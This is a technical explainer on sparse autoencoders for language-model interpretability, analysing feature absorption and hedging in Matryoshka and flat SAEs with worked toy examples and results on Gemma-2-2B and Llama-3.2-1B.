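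The increase in error also depends on the depth of the hierarchy. If a token has four features, each of which implies the one above it, a faithful dictionary needs four active latents, while a fully absorbing one needs only the latent for the most specific feature.

An SAE can reach absorption gradually. In a proof that accompanies *A is for Absorption*, Chanin and colleagues use a number $\delta$ between 0 and 1 for the degree of absorption. The parent latent has the encoder direction $f_1 - \delta f_2$, and the child latent has the decoder direction $f_2 + \delta f_1$. When both features are present, the parent's activation is $1-\delta$ and the child's is 1. The reconstruction is

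$$(1-\delta)\,f_1 + (f_2 + \delta f_1) = f_1 + f_2,$$

which is perfect for every $\delta$. Meanwhile the average sum of activations, which an L1 penalty charges for, falls steadily from 0.5 to 0.4 in the example above. Every small step towards absorption therefore lowers the loss.

Chanin and colleagues saw this happen in an SAE with four latents, trained on four orthogonal features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all of them. When one feature (the child) occurred only together with another (the parent), the parent's latent stopped firing when the child was present. The other two features were unaffected.

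The proof assumes an L1 penalty, whereas the SAEs in the main Gemma-2-2B comparison use BatchTopK, which limits the number of active latents. That number falls only when $\delta$ reaches 1 and the parent's activation is zero. But BatchTopK discards the weakest activations first, so partial absorption makes the parent latent more likely to be dropped. It also reduces the error from dropping it. Discarding a parent activation of $1-\delta$ adds an error of $(1-\delta)^2$, which at $\delta = 0.5$ is a quarter of the error without absorption.

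In a language model, absorption does not lower the L0, because BatchTopK keeps it fixed. When absorption makes one latent's firing unnecessary, another latent fires instead and adds some detail to the reconstruction. At an L0 of 40, a Matryoshka SAE uses some of its 40 firings on parent latents whose directions the child latents could have supplied, which leaves fewer for everything else.

Bussmann and colleagues give lost absorption as the reason to expect a gap. They did not count how many firings absorption saves on Gemma-2-2B, so its loss might account for all of the gap or only part of it. Hedging and dividing the sparsity budget can also raise the error.

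### The shared sparsity budget

The early latents take most of the sparsity budget that the prefixes share. In the SAE with 36,864 latents, which Bussmann, Leask and Nanda trained on layer 8 of Gemma-2-2B, the differences between the L0s of successive prefixes give the average firing rate in each group:

| Latents, in order | Number of losses that include them | Active per token | One latent fires, on average, every |
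|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2,304 | 5 | 22 | 105 tokens |
| 2,305–4,608 | 4 | 3 | 770 tokens |
| 4,609–9,216 | 3 | 2 | 2,300 tokens |
| 9,217–18,432 | 2 | 2 | 4,600 tokens |
| 18,433–36,864 | 1 | 3 | 6,100 tokens |

The published L0s are whole numbers, so the rates below the top row are approximate. Even so, an average latent in the smallest prefix fires more than 50 times as often as one in the outermost group, which makes up half the dictionary.

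Part of this imbalance would exist without nesting. General features occur often in text, and flat SAEs also have a few latents that fire often and many that rarely fire. But when Bussmann, Leask and Nanda plot firing rate against position in the dictionary, without sorting the latents by frequency, the five groups are clearly visible. They attribute the pattern to the number of losses that include each latent.

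Training on the nested loss can raise the full dictionary's error because the loss adds up the errors of all five prefixes, including the full dictionary. Suppose there is room for one more active latent on a token. A latent from the smallest prefix would lower all five errors by 0.1 each, while one from the outermost group would lower only the full dictionary's error, by 0.4. Training favours the early latent because it reduces the nested loss by 0.5 instead of 0.4, but the full dictionary's error is then 0.3 higher than it would be with the late latent. Training a flat SAE would favour the late latent, because its loss includes only the full dictionary's error.

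BatchTopK ranks latents by the size of their activations, not by their effect on the losses, so training can favour early latents only by changing those sizes. The numbers in this example are also invented. In a real SAE, an early latent may improve reconstruction from the small prefixes much more than from the full dictionary, where later latents could supply the same direction. For example, when a parent latent fires alongside its child, the parent is necessary in prefixes without the child, but it would be unnecessary in the full dictionary if the child absorbed its direction.

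### Changing the number of prefixes

If the extra losses cause the higher error, adding more of them should raise it further. Bussmann and colleagues partly tested this by varying the number of prefixes. With equal weights, the full dictionary's error is one of three, five or ten terms in the loss. The average number of losses per latent can be calculated from the group sizes.

| Prefixes | Full dictionary's share of the loss terms | Average losses per latent | Loss recovered, compared with five prefixes | Absorption, compared with five prefixes |
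|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (flat) | 1 | 1.0 | higher | more |
| 3 | 1/3 | 1.5 | higher | more |
| 5 | 1/5 | 1.8 | – | – |
| 10 | 1/10 | 2.6 | much lower | slightly less |

Bussmann and colleagues describe the three-prefix SAE as lying between the Matryoshka and BatchTopK designs. The tradeoff between fidelity and reduced absorption gets worse as nesting increases. Going from five prefixes to ten lowers fidelity a lot but reduces absorption only a little. It also sharply lowers the automated interpretability score, so the ten-prefix SAE does not simply trade accuracy for readability.

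This order is an empirical result from single training runs, and it concerns downstream loss rather than squared error. The constrained-optimum argument implies that the best flat SAE has the lowest squared error, but it does not rank the nested SAEs against each other, because their prefixes end at different places.

Shrinking the smallest prefix may raise the reconstruction error more than adding prefixes does. Nabeshima tried 100 randomly chosen prefixes per batch instead of 10 on the TinyStories model, and the latents looked similar at a quick glance. This informal check didn't measure reconstruction error, but it suggests that adding prefixes need not change an SAE much if their sizes come from the same distribution.

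### The price of an active latent

A different way to study the trade-off is to put a price on each active latent and ask when a specific latent is worth its price. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, do this for a family of $K$ child concepts, such as apple, banana and pear, that share a parent direction. The parent direction $v$ is a unit vector. Child $i$ has the vector

$$u_i = v + \alpha r_i,$$

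where the residuals $r_i$ are unit vectors orthogonal to $v$ and to one another, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the part that is specific to each child. Each child is present independently with the same probability. If the set $S$ of children present on a token has $k$ members, their vectors add up to

$$x = k v + \alpha \sum_{j \in S} r_j.$$

The loss on the token is the squared error plus a price $\lambda$ for each active latent. Zhang and colleagues compare two ways in which a flat SAE could encode it:

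| Encoding | Active latents | Squared error | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One latent for each child present | $k$ | 0 | $\lambda k$ |
| One latent for the parent | 1 | $\alpha^2 k$ | $\lambda + \alpha^2 k$ |

The costs are equal when

$$\lambda_c = \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}.$$

Below this price the child latents are cheaper, and above it the parent latent is.

For a Matryoshka SAE, Zhang and colleagues assume that the first latent points along $v$ and that later latents represent the residuals. The parent latent then fires regardless. Each residual latent that fires adds a penalty of $\lambda$ and removes an error of $\alpha^2$, so firing is worthwhile only when $\lambda < \alpha^2$. This threshold is $\alpha^2/(k-1)$ lower than the flat SAE's. With $\alpha^2 = 0.25$ and two children present, the flat SAE keeps the detail for $\lambda$ up to 0.5, while the Matryoshka SAE keeps it only up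 to 0.25.

This shift is in the same direction as the measured gap. With a sparsity penalty of 0.4 per active latent, the flat SAE reconstructs the token perfectly, while the Matryoshka SAE encodes only the parent and leaves an error of 0.5 out of a squared norm of 4.5, or 11%. But the two SAEs are not at matched sparsity, since the flat SAE uses two active latents and the Matryoshka SAE uses one. If both use two, the Matryoshka SAE can encode the parent and one residual, and its error falls to 0.25, or 5.6%. It would need a third latent to reconstruct the token perfectly, because the parent latent fires in addition to the two residuals. The same extra firing raises the L0 from 0.4 to 0.5 in the two-feature example.

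The flat formula has no finite value when only one child is present, which is common in text because a token that is the name "Lily" is not also the name "Sue". A single child latent then reconstructs the token perfectly and incurs no more sparsity penalty than the parent latent, so switching to the parent never improves the flat SAE's loss, however large the penalty. The Matryoshka SAE still drops the detail when the penalty is above $\alpha^2$. In this model, the two designs differ most when children are mutually exclusive.

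Zhang and colleagues use "absorption" to mean the switch to the parent latent, in which the children disappear into a shared direction. The term usually means that a child latent takes over the parent's direction. A lower threshold for Matryoshka SAEs therefore does not contradict the finding that they have less absorption in the usual sense, as *HiPACE* itself points out.

The nested threshold depends on the assumption that the first latent aligns with the parent, and the model does not quite satisfy it. The single direction that reconstructs these activations best is the average of the child vectors,

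$$v + \frac{\alpha}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} r_i,$$

which leans away from $v$ at an angle whose tangent is $\alpha/\sqrt{K}$. With eight children and $\alpha^2 = 0.25$, the angle is about 10 degrees, and it shrinks as the family grows. The derivation also takes the smallest prefix to be a single latent, whereas the smallest prefix in the main Gemma-2-2B experiment has 2,048.

The evidence is stronger for the flat threshold than for the nested one. On simulated activations, the parent began to give the lower loss within 15% of the predicted threshold in all 30 settings, but this test compared the losses of the two encodings directly and trained no SAE. Trained TopK SAEs switched close to the predicted threshold in 12 of 16 settings. Zhang and colleagues call the lower threshold for Matryoshka SAEs a hypothesis, though they report that simulations also confirm it. Their main tests on a language model,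 Pythia-160M, used flat TopK SAEs. Their preregistered measure failed there, with a correlation of +0.41 when they had required −0.6 or lower. They then developed a measure based on decoder directions, which gave correlations of −0.61 and −0.91 in two layers on concept families they had not used to design it.

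## Why do early latents contain parts of child features that are absent?

A small prefix has too few latents to give every feature its own. When a child feature has no latent in the prefix, the parent's latent can lower the average reconstruction error by always adding a little of the child, even on tokens where the parent occurs without it. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin et al.) calls this *hedging* and uses a two-feature example to show exactly how much of the child the latent takes on.

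### One latent for two features

Suppose an SAE has a single latent, zero biases, and one unit vector that serves as both encoder and decoder direction (a *tied* SAE). The vector lies at an angle $t$ from the parent $f_1$ towards the child $f_2$:

$$\ell = \cos t\, f_1 + \sin t\, f_2 .$$

The latent's activation is $\ell \cdot x$ and the reconstruction is $(\ell \cdot x)\,\ell$, so the squared error is $\|x\|^2 - (\ell \cdot x)^2$. When the parent occurs alone, with probability $p$, this is $1-\cos^2 t = \sin^2 t$. When both features occur, with probability $q$, it is $2 - (\cos t + \sin t)^2 = 1 - \sin 2t$. The expected error is therefore

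$$E(t) = p \sin^2 t + q\,(1 - \sin 2t).$$

Its derivative, $p \sin 2t - 2q \cos 2t$, is zero when

$$\tan 2t = \frac{2q}{p}.$$

The pure parent direction, $t = 0$, minimizes the error only if the child never occurs. Tilting toward the child by a small angle $t$, in radians, adds about $p\,t^2$ to the error on tokens with the parent alone and removes about $2q\,t$ on tokens with both features. Since $t^2$ is far smaller than $t$ near zero, a small enough tilt lowers the total error however rare the child is.

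With $p = 0.3$ and $q = 0.1$, the best tilt is about 17 degrees, and the expected error falls from 0.100 to 0.070.

| Features present | Share of tokens | Reconstruction without tilt | Squared error | Reconstruction with tilt | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $f_1$ | 30% | $f_1$ | 0 | $0.92 f_1 + 0.28 f_2$ | 0.08 |
| $f_1 + f_2$ | 10% | $f_1$ | 1 | $1.19 f_1 + 0.36 f_2$ | 0.45 |

When the parent appears alone, the reconstruction still contains 0.28 of the absent child. Tilting the latent toward the child lowers the average squared error, because squaring penalises one large error more than several small ones. The tilt adds 0.08 to the squared error on the 30% of tokens where the parent appears alone, and removes 0.55 on the 10% where the child is also present.

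When the child is absent, the reconstruction still contains $\tfrac{1}{2}\sin 2t$ of it, which equals $q/\sqrt{p^2 + 4q^2}$. This amount never exceeds one half, and for a rare child it is close to $q/p$. If the child occurs with the parent one time in a hundred, the reconstruction contains about 0.01 of the child. The reconstruction of a parent with many rare children therefore contains a little of each. If ten mutually exclusive children shared the 10% of tokens equally, the reconstruction of the parent alone would contain about 0.025 of each.

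These results agree with the loss curves that Chanin and colleagues calculated for the same setup. They write the latent as $(1-\alpha) f_1 + \alpha f_2$, rescaled to unit length, where $\alpha = 0$ is the parent and $\alpha = 0.5$ is an equal mixture. Both published curves have a single minimum between these two points. In the formula, the minimum is at $\alpha \approx 0.23$ for the probabilities above and at $\alpha \approx 0.46$ for the reverse case, $p = 0.1$ and $q = 0.3$. The latent in the reverse case lies 40 degrees from the parent. When only the parent is present, the reconstruction then contains almost half of the absent child.

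A trained SAE with separate encoder and decoder directions behaves much the same way. Chanin and colleagues trained a single latent on data in which the parent occurred on 25% of tokens and the child on a fifth of those, so $p = 0.20$ and $q = 0.05$. The latent's child component was about a quarter of its parent component in both the encoder and the decoder, close to the 0.24 that the formula predicts.

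### The effect of a sparsity penalty

Although sparsity pressure causes absorption, adjusting it does not reduce hedging for hierarchical features. In the tied example, the average activation is $(p+q)\cos t + q \sin t$, which rises only from 0.400 to 0.412 as the latent tilts by 17 degrees. With an L1 coefficient of 0.1, the tilt adds about 0.001 to the penalty but lowers the reconstruction error by 0.030. Chanin and colleagues plotted the loss with coefficients of 0 and 0.1 and found the minimum in the same place. By the formula, it moves less than a fifth of a degree, away from the parent.

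A much larger coefficient would not help either, because any penalty strong enough to prevent the tilt would also switch the latent off. With coefficient $\lambda$, the slope of the total loss at $t = 0$ is $-q(2-\lambda)$, so a slight tilt lowers the loss for any $\lambda$ below 2. At $\lambda = 2$, the loss is lowest when a latent along $f_1$ never fires, since an activation of $a$ removes only $2a - a^2$ from the squared error and adds a penalty of $2a$.

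Limiting the number of active latents, as TopK and BatchTopK do, does not affect the tilt. The latent fires on the same 40% of tokens whether it points along the parent feature or partly towards the child, so its contribution to L0 does not change.

### Features that are only correlated

Hedging does not require a hierarchy. Chanin and colleagues trained single-latent SAEs on four versions of the two-feature data. In each version $f_1$ occurs on 25% of tokens, and only the probability of $f_2$ changes.

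A simplified latent that activates at 1 when $f_1$ is present and 0 otherwise is enough to predict the results. The decoder bias that minimises squared error is the average activation vector on tokens without $f_1$. The best decoder direction is the average on tokens with $f_1$ minus that bias, so it includes the other feature, $f_2$, with coefficient $P(f_2 \mid f_1) - P(f_2 \mid \text{not } f_1)$.

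| Relation between the features | $P(f_2 \mid f_1)$ | $P(f_2 \mid \text{not } f_1)$ | Predicted $f_2$ in the bias | Predicted $f_2$ in the latent | $f_2$ in the trained latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | none |
| Hierarchical | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | +0.2 | positive |
| Positively correlated | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | +0.1 | positive with a weak L1 penalty, none with a strong one |
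| Anti-correlated | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.1 | negative |

When the features are independent, the latent matches $f_1$ exactly, but the decoder bias contains $f_2$ with magnitude 0.2, the probability that $f_2$ occurs. Adding 0.2 of $f_2$ to every reconstruction lowers the average error from the missing feature from 0.20 to 0.16. Chanin and colleagues compare the bias to a latent that is always on. Every feature is then a child of the bias, which contains part of any feature that has no latent of its own.

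With positively correlated features, whether the trained latent mixes in $f_2$ depends on the L1 penalty. It did at an L1 coefficient of 0.001 but not at 0.1. $f_2$ occurs without $f_1$ on 7.5% of tokens, and a latent that contains part of $f_2$ can fire on those tokens too. These extra activations increase the L1 penalty, and if the correlation is weak enough, the increase is larger than the reduction in loss from mixing in $f_2$. In a hierarchy there are no such tokens, because the child feature never occurs without its parent.

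When the features are anti-correlated, the bias adds $f_2$ to every reconstruction, and the latent subtracts some of it when $f_1$ is present. A stronger L1 penalty does not remove this negative component, because the component doesn't make the latent fire more often.

Chanin and colleagues then gave the SAE two latents, one for each feature. The SAE recovered $f_1$ and $f_2$ exactly, whether the features were positively correlated or anti-correlated. In the positive case they used the same weak penalty that had allowed hedging in the single-latent SAE, so the improvement came from the second latent. When the features are hierarchical, a second latent removes the need to hedge but makes absorption possible.

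### How hedging differs from absorption

Hedging and absorption can arise from the same parent and child. Which one appears depends largely on whether the child has a latent.

| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | sparsity pressure | squared reconstruction error |
| Latents available | parent and child each have one | the parent has one, the child does not |
| Parent latent's encoder | $f_1 - f_2$ | $f_1 + 0.3 f_2$ |
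| Parent latent's decoder | $f_1$ | $f_1 + 0.3 f_2$ |
| Effect of a wider dictionary | more absorption | less hedging |
| Relation needed between features | hierarchy | any correlation |

The table gives the directions for the example with $p = 0.3$ and $q = 0.1$, before rescaling to unit length. Hedging changes the parent latent's encoder and decoder in the same way, whereas absorption changes only its encoder. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), also distinguishes absorption, which lowers the sparsity penalty without changing the reconstruction, from hedging, which lowers the reconstruction error.

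Absorption leaves gaps in where the parent latent fires, whereas a parent latent with hedging still fires on all the right tokens but adds part of an absent child to the reconstruction. It also fires more strongly when the child is present. In the example, its activation is 1.25 on tokens with both features and 0.96 on tokens with the parent alone. The texts that activate the latent most strongly would then all contain the child, so someone who labels the latent from those texts could mistake a general feature for a specific one.

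Because width has opposite effects on the two problems, no single dictionary size avoids both. They also push the parent latent's encoder in opposite directions along $f_2$, so changing the weights of the nested losses can partly balance one against the other.

### A small prefix as a narrow SAE

For each prefix size $m$, the Matryoshka loss includes the reconstruction loss of an SAE with only $m$ latents. A child latent outside the prefix contributes nothing to that term, so the calculation for a narrow SAE applies.

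In the main Gemma-2-2B experiment, the smallest prefix has 2,048 latents, fewer than the 2,304 dimensions of the model's residual stream. This prefix therefore cannot represent every direction in the activations, let alone every feature the model represents in superposition. At that size, many correlated features must lack a latent.

Readers discussing Nabeshima's original post compared a Matryoshka SAE with an ordinary SAE on toy data that had one parent feature and two mutually exclusive children. The Matryoshka SAE had three latents, with a prefix of one. Its prefix latent mixed the children into the parent, and an ordinary SAE with a single latent learned the same kind of mixture. In Nabeshima's toy model, using every possible prefix length in every batch did not remove the mixing either, because some prefixes still include the parent latent without the child latent.

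The same discussion raised the question of whether the mixture is a mistake. If a parent usually occurs with one of its children, the activations form one cluster for the parent alone and one for the parent with each child. A latent that points towards the middle of these clusters is a reasonable way to represent "one of these is present". That may be good enough for a user who only wants to know when the latent fires. It is worse for steering, where the user adds a latent's decoder direction to the activations to change the model's behaviour, because this would also add some of each child.

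Prefixes can also have too few active latents. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, showed that an SAE with enough latents for every feature still mixes correlated features if its L0 is too low. In their smallest test, five features each occurred on 40% of inputs, so a faithful SAE needed an L0 of 2. A BatchTopK SAE recovered all five at an L0 of 2, but at 1.8 the latents for four of the features each took on part of the fifth, with which they were correlated. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had started the SAE with the lower L0 at the correct solution, and training moved it away.

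In a larger test with 50 features and a true L0 of 11, the mixing lowered the error substantially. At an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had a mean-squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for a dictionary made of the true features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also prove that when L0 is below its true value, the correct dictionary is not a local minimum of the error, because a small change towards mixed latents always lowers it.

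This matters for Matryoshka SAEs because the smallest prefix gets only part of the shared sparsity budget. If the number of general features in a token exceeds the number of active latents in the prefix, the prefix must omit some of those features, and its active latents can lower the error by also representing parts of the omitted ones. Nobody knows the true L0 of a language model's activations, so this second source of mixing is plausible for the Gemma-2-2B SAEs but hard to confirm.

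Latents distorted by too little capacity may stay distorted even if capacity is added later. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso raised an SAE's L0 from 2 to the correct value of 11 during training, many latents were still wrong at the end. When they lowered it from 20 to 11 instead, the SAE learned the correct features. In a Matryoshka SAE, the small prefixes stay narrow throughout training.

### Why later latents do not simply subtract the child

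The two-feature example suggests that when activations cannot be negative, it is difficult for later latents to remove what an early latent wrongly adds, even though the full dictionary has a latent for the child. What follows is an inference from that example, not a measurement on a trained language-model SAE.

With a tilt of 17 degrees, the first latent leaves these errors for the rest of the dictionary to correct:

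| Features present | Remaining error vector | Average contribution to the squared error |
|---|---|---|
| $f_1$ | $0.08 f_1 - 0.28 f_2$ | 0.025 |
| $f_1 + f_2$ | $-0.19 f_1 + 0.64 f_2$ | 0.045 |

The two error vectors point in exactly opposite directions. If activations could be negative, one more latent could correct both errors, with a positive activation on tokens with the child and a negative one on tokens without it. Since activations are never negative, the latent can correct only one error. Correcting the error on tokens with the child lowers the loss most, so the latent becomes a child latent. It is inactive on tokens with the parent alone, and the 0.28 of $f_2$ stays in their reconstruction.

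The SAE could remove the rest with another latent that fires when the parent is present without the child and whose decoder direction points away from the child. But this latent would fire on 30% of tokens, raising L0 from 0.5 to 0.8, and it would represent only the absence of a feature. With a fixed sparsity budget, the SAE would usually lower the error more by using those firings for features that are present.

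Training on the full dictionary's loss does reduce the tilt, because that loss also includes the error on tokens with the parent alone. Suppose there are two prefixes with equal weights, one with only the parent latent and one with both latents. If the child latent corrects every token on which the child occurs, the nested loss is

$$2p \sin^2 t + q\,(1 - \sin 2t),$$

and its minimum is at $\tan 2t = q/p$. The tilt falls to about 9 degrees, and the reconstruction of the parent alone contains 0.16 of the child instead of 0.28. The full dictionary's error is 0.008, or 2.3% of the variance. A faithful dictionary has no error at the same L0 of 0.5. Hedging can therefore make the full reconstruction worse even where absorption would not save any error.

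The tilt also depends on the position of the child latent. The main experiment uses five equally weighted prefixes, so a parent latent in the smallest prefix contributes to all five losses. If the child latent is in the outermost group, four of those losses are computed without it, and the same calculation gives a tilt of 14 degrees. If it is in the second group, only one loss is computed without it, and the tilt is 4 degrees. Among children that occur equally often, the early latent should therefore contain more of a child feature the later that child's own latent comes.

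Nabeshima's toy results fit this account. Parent latents fired slightly more strongly when a child was present. Child latents had small negative components along the parent and along the parent's other children. The bottom row of the table shows the same effect for the parent, since the vector that the child latent must add has a negative $f_1$ component. When one child is present, its latent can cancel the traces of absent siblings that the parent latent adds, but these traces remain when the parent occurs alone because no child latent fires.

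A real SAE has many other latents active on each token, and some of their decoder directions may happen to cancel part of the distortion. Features in a language model also overlap, unlike the orthogonal features in the example. The example explains why complete cancellation is unlikely, but not how much distortion remains in practice.

### When the child is stronger than the parent

So far the early latent has been mostly a parent latent, with some of the child mixed in. A reader of Nabeshima's post objected that this need not happen if the child feature is much stronger. In the reader's example, the parent has magnitude 2 on 30% of tokens and the child has magnitude 10 on 15%. The parent then contributes $0.3 \times 2^2 = 1.2$ to the average squared norm and the child $0.15 \times 10^2 = 15$. The reader expected the SAE to learn the child first and merge the parent into it, which would be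 absorption.

The calculation for a single latent supports the objection. The best direction is 78 degrees from the parent and almost exactly along $2f_1 + 10f_2$, the activation when both features are present. When the parent occurs alone, the latent reconstructs only about 4% of it. A later latent can then represent the parent on those tokens and stay off when the child is present. This reverses the order of the two latents, and the nested loss does not correct it because it rewards early latents for removing error and has no term for generality.

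For a parent of magnitude $m_1$ and a child of magnitude $m_2$, the single latent points closer to the child when

$$\frac{m_2}{m_1} > \sqrt{\frac{p+q}{q}}.$$

For this reversal to occur, a child that accompanies a quarter of the parent's occurrences must have more than twice the parent's magnitude, and one that accompanies a hundredth must have more than ten times the parent's magnitude. The reversal cannot occur in the single-latent experiments of Chanin and colleagues, because every feature there has a magnitude of 1.

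In the absorption example from Gemma-2-2B, the latent for "short" fired about five times as strongly as the main "starts with S" latent, which gives a rough sense of scale. If the features differed by the same factor, "short" would have to make up more than 4% of all words beginning with S before a single latent would represent it rather than the parent. The word is almost certainly much rarer than that. The reader who raised the objection also acknowledged that the problem might never arise in real language models.

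A prefix with 2,048 latents can fail in a less extreme way, because it has room for both a general feature and its strongest, most frequent children. If a parent latent and a child latent are both in the smallest prefix, all five losses include both, so no loss requires the parent to work without the child. Sparsity pressure can then cause absorption between them, just as in a flat SAE. Drawing prefix lengths at random would sometimes separate the two, but only rarely if they are close together in the dictionary.

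## How strong is the distortion in language models?

SAEs trained on language models show signs of hedging, and the effect is much stronger in dictionaries of 4,096 latents or fewer than in larger ones. The smallest prefix in the main Gemma-2-2B experiment has 2,048 latents, well within that range. But the hedging measurements come from separately trained narrow SAEs, and no published study appears to have measured it in the prefixes of a Matryoshka SAE trained on a language model.

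### The hedging degree

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so researchers can't check latents against them as they can on toy data. Chanin and colleagues instead look for hedging by adding latents to a trained SAE. Suppose an old latent contains part of a feature that has no latent of its own. If a new latent then represents that feature, training should remove that part from the old latent, moving the old latent's decoder direction along the new latent's direction.

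They call their measure the *hedging degree* and compute it in five steps:

1. Train an SAE with $L$ latents on 250 million tokens of the Pile, a large public collection of text.
2. Make a copy and add 64 latents to it, each starting in a random direction.
3. Train both SAEs on the same further 250 million tokens.
4. For each of the $L$ original latents, subtract its decoder direction in the unextended SAE from its decoder direction in the extended one.
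5. Measure how much of this difference lies along the 64 new decoder directions, and subtract the amount that lies along 64 random directions.

The unextended SAE is a control. Latents keep changing as training continues, so both SAEs are trained on the same tokens to account for changes that would have happened without the extension.

Let $\delta_i$ be the difference for latent $i$, with all decoder directions scaled to unit length. The hedging degree is

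$$h = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\Big(\|P_{\text{new}}\,\delta_i\| - \|P_{\text{rand}}\,\delta_i\|\Big),$$

where $P_{\text{new}}$ projects a vector onto the space spanned by the new decoder directions and $P_{\text{rand}}$ projects it onto the space spanned by the random ones. If the columns of $W$ are the directions, the projection is $W(W^\top W)^{-1}W^\top$.

The subtraction matters because the span of any 64 directions contains part of a vector by chance. Gemma-2-2B's residual stream has 2,304 dimensions, so 64 random directions span one thirty-sixth of them and capture, on average, about a sixth of a vector's length. If the old latents' movement is unrelated to the new latents, $h$ is close to zero. If all of the movement lies in the span of the new latents, $h$ is about five-sixths of the movement's average length.

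In the two-feature example, hedging tilts the parent latent 17 degrees towards the child. If a new latent represents the child and the parent latent's decoder returns to $f_1$, the decoder moves by 0.29, almost entirely along $f_2$. Subtracting the chance amount of about 0.05 leaves 0.24, which this latent would add to the sum.

Chanin and colleagues measure hedging with decoder directions because absorption also changes the parent's encoder. When the child gets its own latent in the example, the parent's encoder can go from $f_1 + 0.3f_2$ to $f_1 - f_2$. Removing hedging accounts for only 0.3 of this 1.3 change along $f_2$, and absorption accounts for the rest. The parent's decoder ends at $f_1$ whether or not absorption occurs, so its change reflects only hedging.

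Absorption can still lower the score, because it changes the child latent's decoder. If the new latent points along $f_1+f_2$ instead of $f_2$, the parent's movement along it is 0.17 rather than 0.29. The hedging degree would then understate how much of the child the parent latent had contained.

### Results on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B

Chanin and colleagues applied the test to SAEs with an L1 penalty and to BatchTopK SAEs. They ran most of the experiments on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and checked the results on Llama-3.2-1B, mainly at layer 7. They do not distinguish between the two models in their written conclusions.

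| What they varied | Range | Effect on the hedging degree |
|---|---|---|
| Number of latents | 128 to 65,536 | far higher at 4,096 and below, above zero everywhere |
| L0 | about 5 to 200 | somewhat higher for BatchTopK at very low L0 |
| Layer | early to late | small |
| Sparsity method | L1 or BatchTopK | higher for BatchTopK |

The toy calculation predicts the increase at small widths, since a narrow SAE leaves more features without a latent. But the hedging degree is an average over all the old latents, so it can fall as the dictionary grows even if the affected latents are equally distorted. If each of the 64 new latents removed the same 0.24 from exactly one old latent and nothing else changed, the hedging degree would be 0.12 for an SAE with 128 latents, 0.004 for one with 4,096 and 0.0002 for one with 65,536.

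In a real SAE, one missing feature may be mixed into many old latents, and into more of them as the dictionary grows, which would offset some of this dilution. The score can also be too low for narrow SAEs, because an SAE with 128 latents lacks thousands of features, and 64 more latents can remove only a small part of what it has mixed in. The measured trend therefore supports the claim that narrow SAEs hedge more, but a score ten times higher doesn't mean each latent is ten times more distorted.

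The small positive scores of the widest SAEs are also hard to interpret. Trained decoder directions tend to lie where the activations vary most, while random directions point anywhere with equal probability. Changes in the old latents probably concentrate where the activations vary most too, so they could overlap more with the new latents than with random directions even without hedging. A stricter control would use the decoder directions of randomly chosen existing latents from the same SAE. Chanin and colleagues are probably right that hedging persists at 65,536 latents, because even very large SAEs miss features, but a score slightly above the random-direction baseline is weak evidence for it.

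The difference between BatchTopK and L1 has several possible causes. Chanin and colleagues suggest that the L1 penalty removes some hedging between features that are positively correlated but not hierarchical, as it did in their toy data. But their default BatchTopK SAEs also had an L0 of 25, compared with about 50 for the default L1 SAEs, and were trained with a learning rate about four times higher. A higher learning rate can move old latents further during the same 250 million tokens, and the score depends on how far they move. The difference in scores may therefore reflect how quickly old latents change when new ones are added, more than how much each method hedges.

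### The choice of 64 new latents

Chanin and colleagues varied the number of added latents, $N$, for a BatchTopK SAE with 8,192 latents and found that the hedging degree rose until $N$ was about 250. They chose $N = 64$ because it is small compared with the residual stream's 2,304 dimensions but large enough that no single new latent determines the result. It also falls near the middle of the rising curve.

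Adding more latents has two opposing effects. More of the missing features get a latent, so the old latents can lose more hedging. But a larger set of random directions also contains more of any movement by chance. The chance share of a vector's length is about $\sqrt{N/2304}$, which is 17% for 64 latents and 33% for 250. With 2,304 independent new directions, both projections would contain all of every vector, and the score would be zero however much the SAE had hedged.

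The hedging degree therefore has no natural scale. It can rank SAEs tested with the same $N$ on the same model, but it doesn't measure what fraction of a latent belongs to other features.

In an earlier experiment, the same researchers started with an L1 SAE of 64 latents on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and added 64 at a time until it had 512. To make the widths comparable, they continued training each one until it had seen the same 600 million tokens. About 40–50% of the change in the old latents lay within the space spanned by each new group, compared with about 2% for a random group of 64. This share fell as the SAE grew. New latents clearly have a specific effect on old ones at these widths, but the percentages describe the direction of the change, not its size.

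### A latent for stylesheets

Chanin and colleagues also studied the effect of adding a single latent. They trained an L1 SAE with 8,192 latents on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B for 250 million tokens, then added one latent to a copy and trained both versions for another 250 million tokens.

The new latent fired on CSS files in web pages. CSS sets a page's fonts, colours and layout, and an HTML page usually loads it from a separate file. The text that activated the latent most strongly included references to these files, such as the stylesheet of Bootstrap, a popular web design toolkit.

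They then ranked the 8,192 old latents by how much of the new latent's direction each had lost. Latent 3094 had lost the most. It fired on the HTML attribute "rel", which specifies the kind of file a page is linking to. This is commonly a stylesheet, but it can also be another file, such as an icon.

Hedging predicts this pattern. The "rel" latent represented a general feature, and it had apparently contained part of a common special case that had no latent of its own. Once the SAE had a latent for CSS files, the "rel" latent lost some of that component. If the change had been unrelated to the latents' meanings, a latent so closely connected to CSS would have been unlikely to rank first out of 8,192.

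This is still one example, and the labels come from reading the strongest activations. The relation may also be a correlation rather than a strict hierarchy, because CSS file names appear in text without a "rel" attribute, but hedging can occur in either case.

The case study also records whether a latent gained or lost the new direction. The hedging degree does not, because its formula uses only the length of each projection and so counts gains and losses equally. This is reasonable for a general measure, since latents for anti-correlated features should gain the component they had been subtracting. But reporting gains and losses separately would show whether hierarchical features, which should produce losses, account for most of the score.

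### Measures that need no extra training

Measuring the hedging degree of one SAE takes 750 million tokens of training, with 250 million for the original SAE and 250 million for each of its two copies. Testing an SAE that someone else has released still requires training two copies of it further. Chanin and colleagues list this training requirement as a limitation, and also note that they tested no model larger than Gemma-2-2B.

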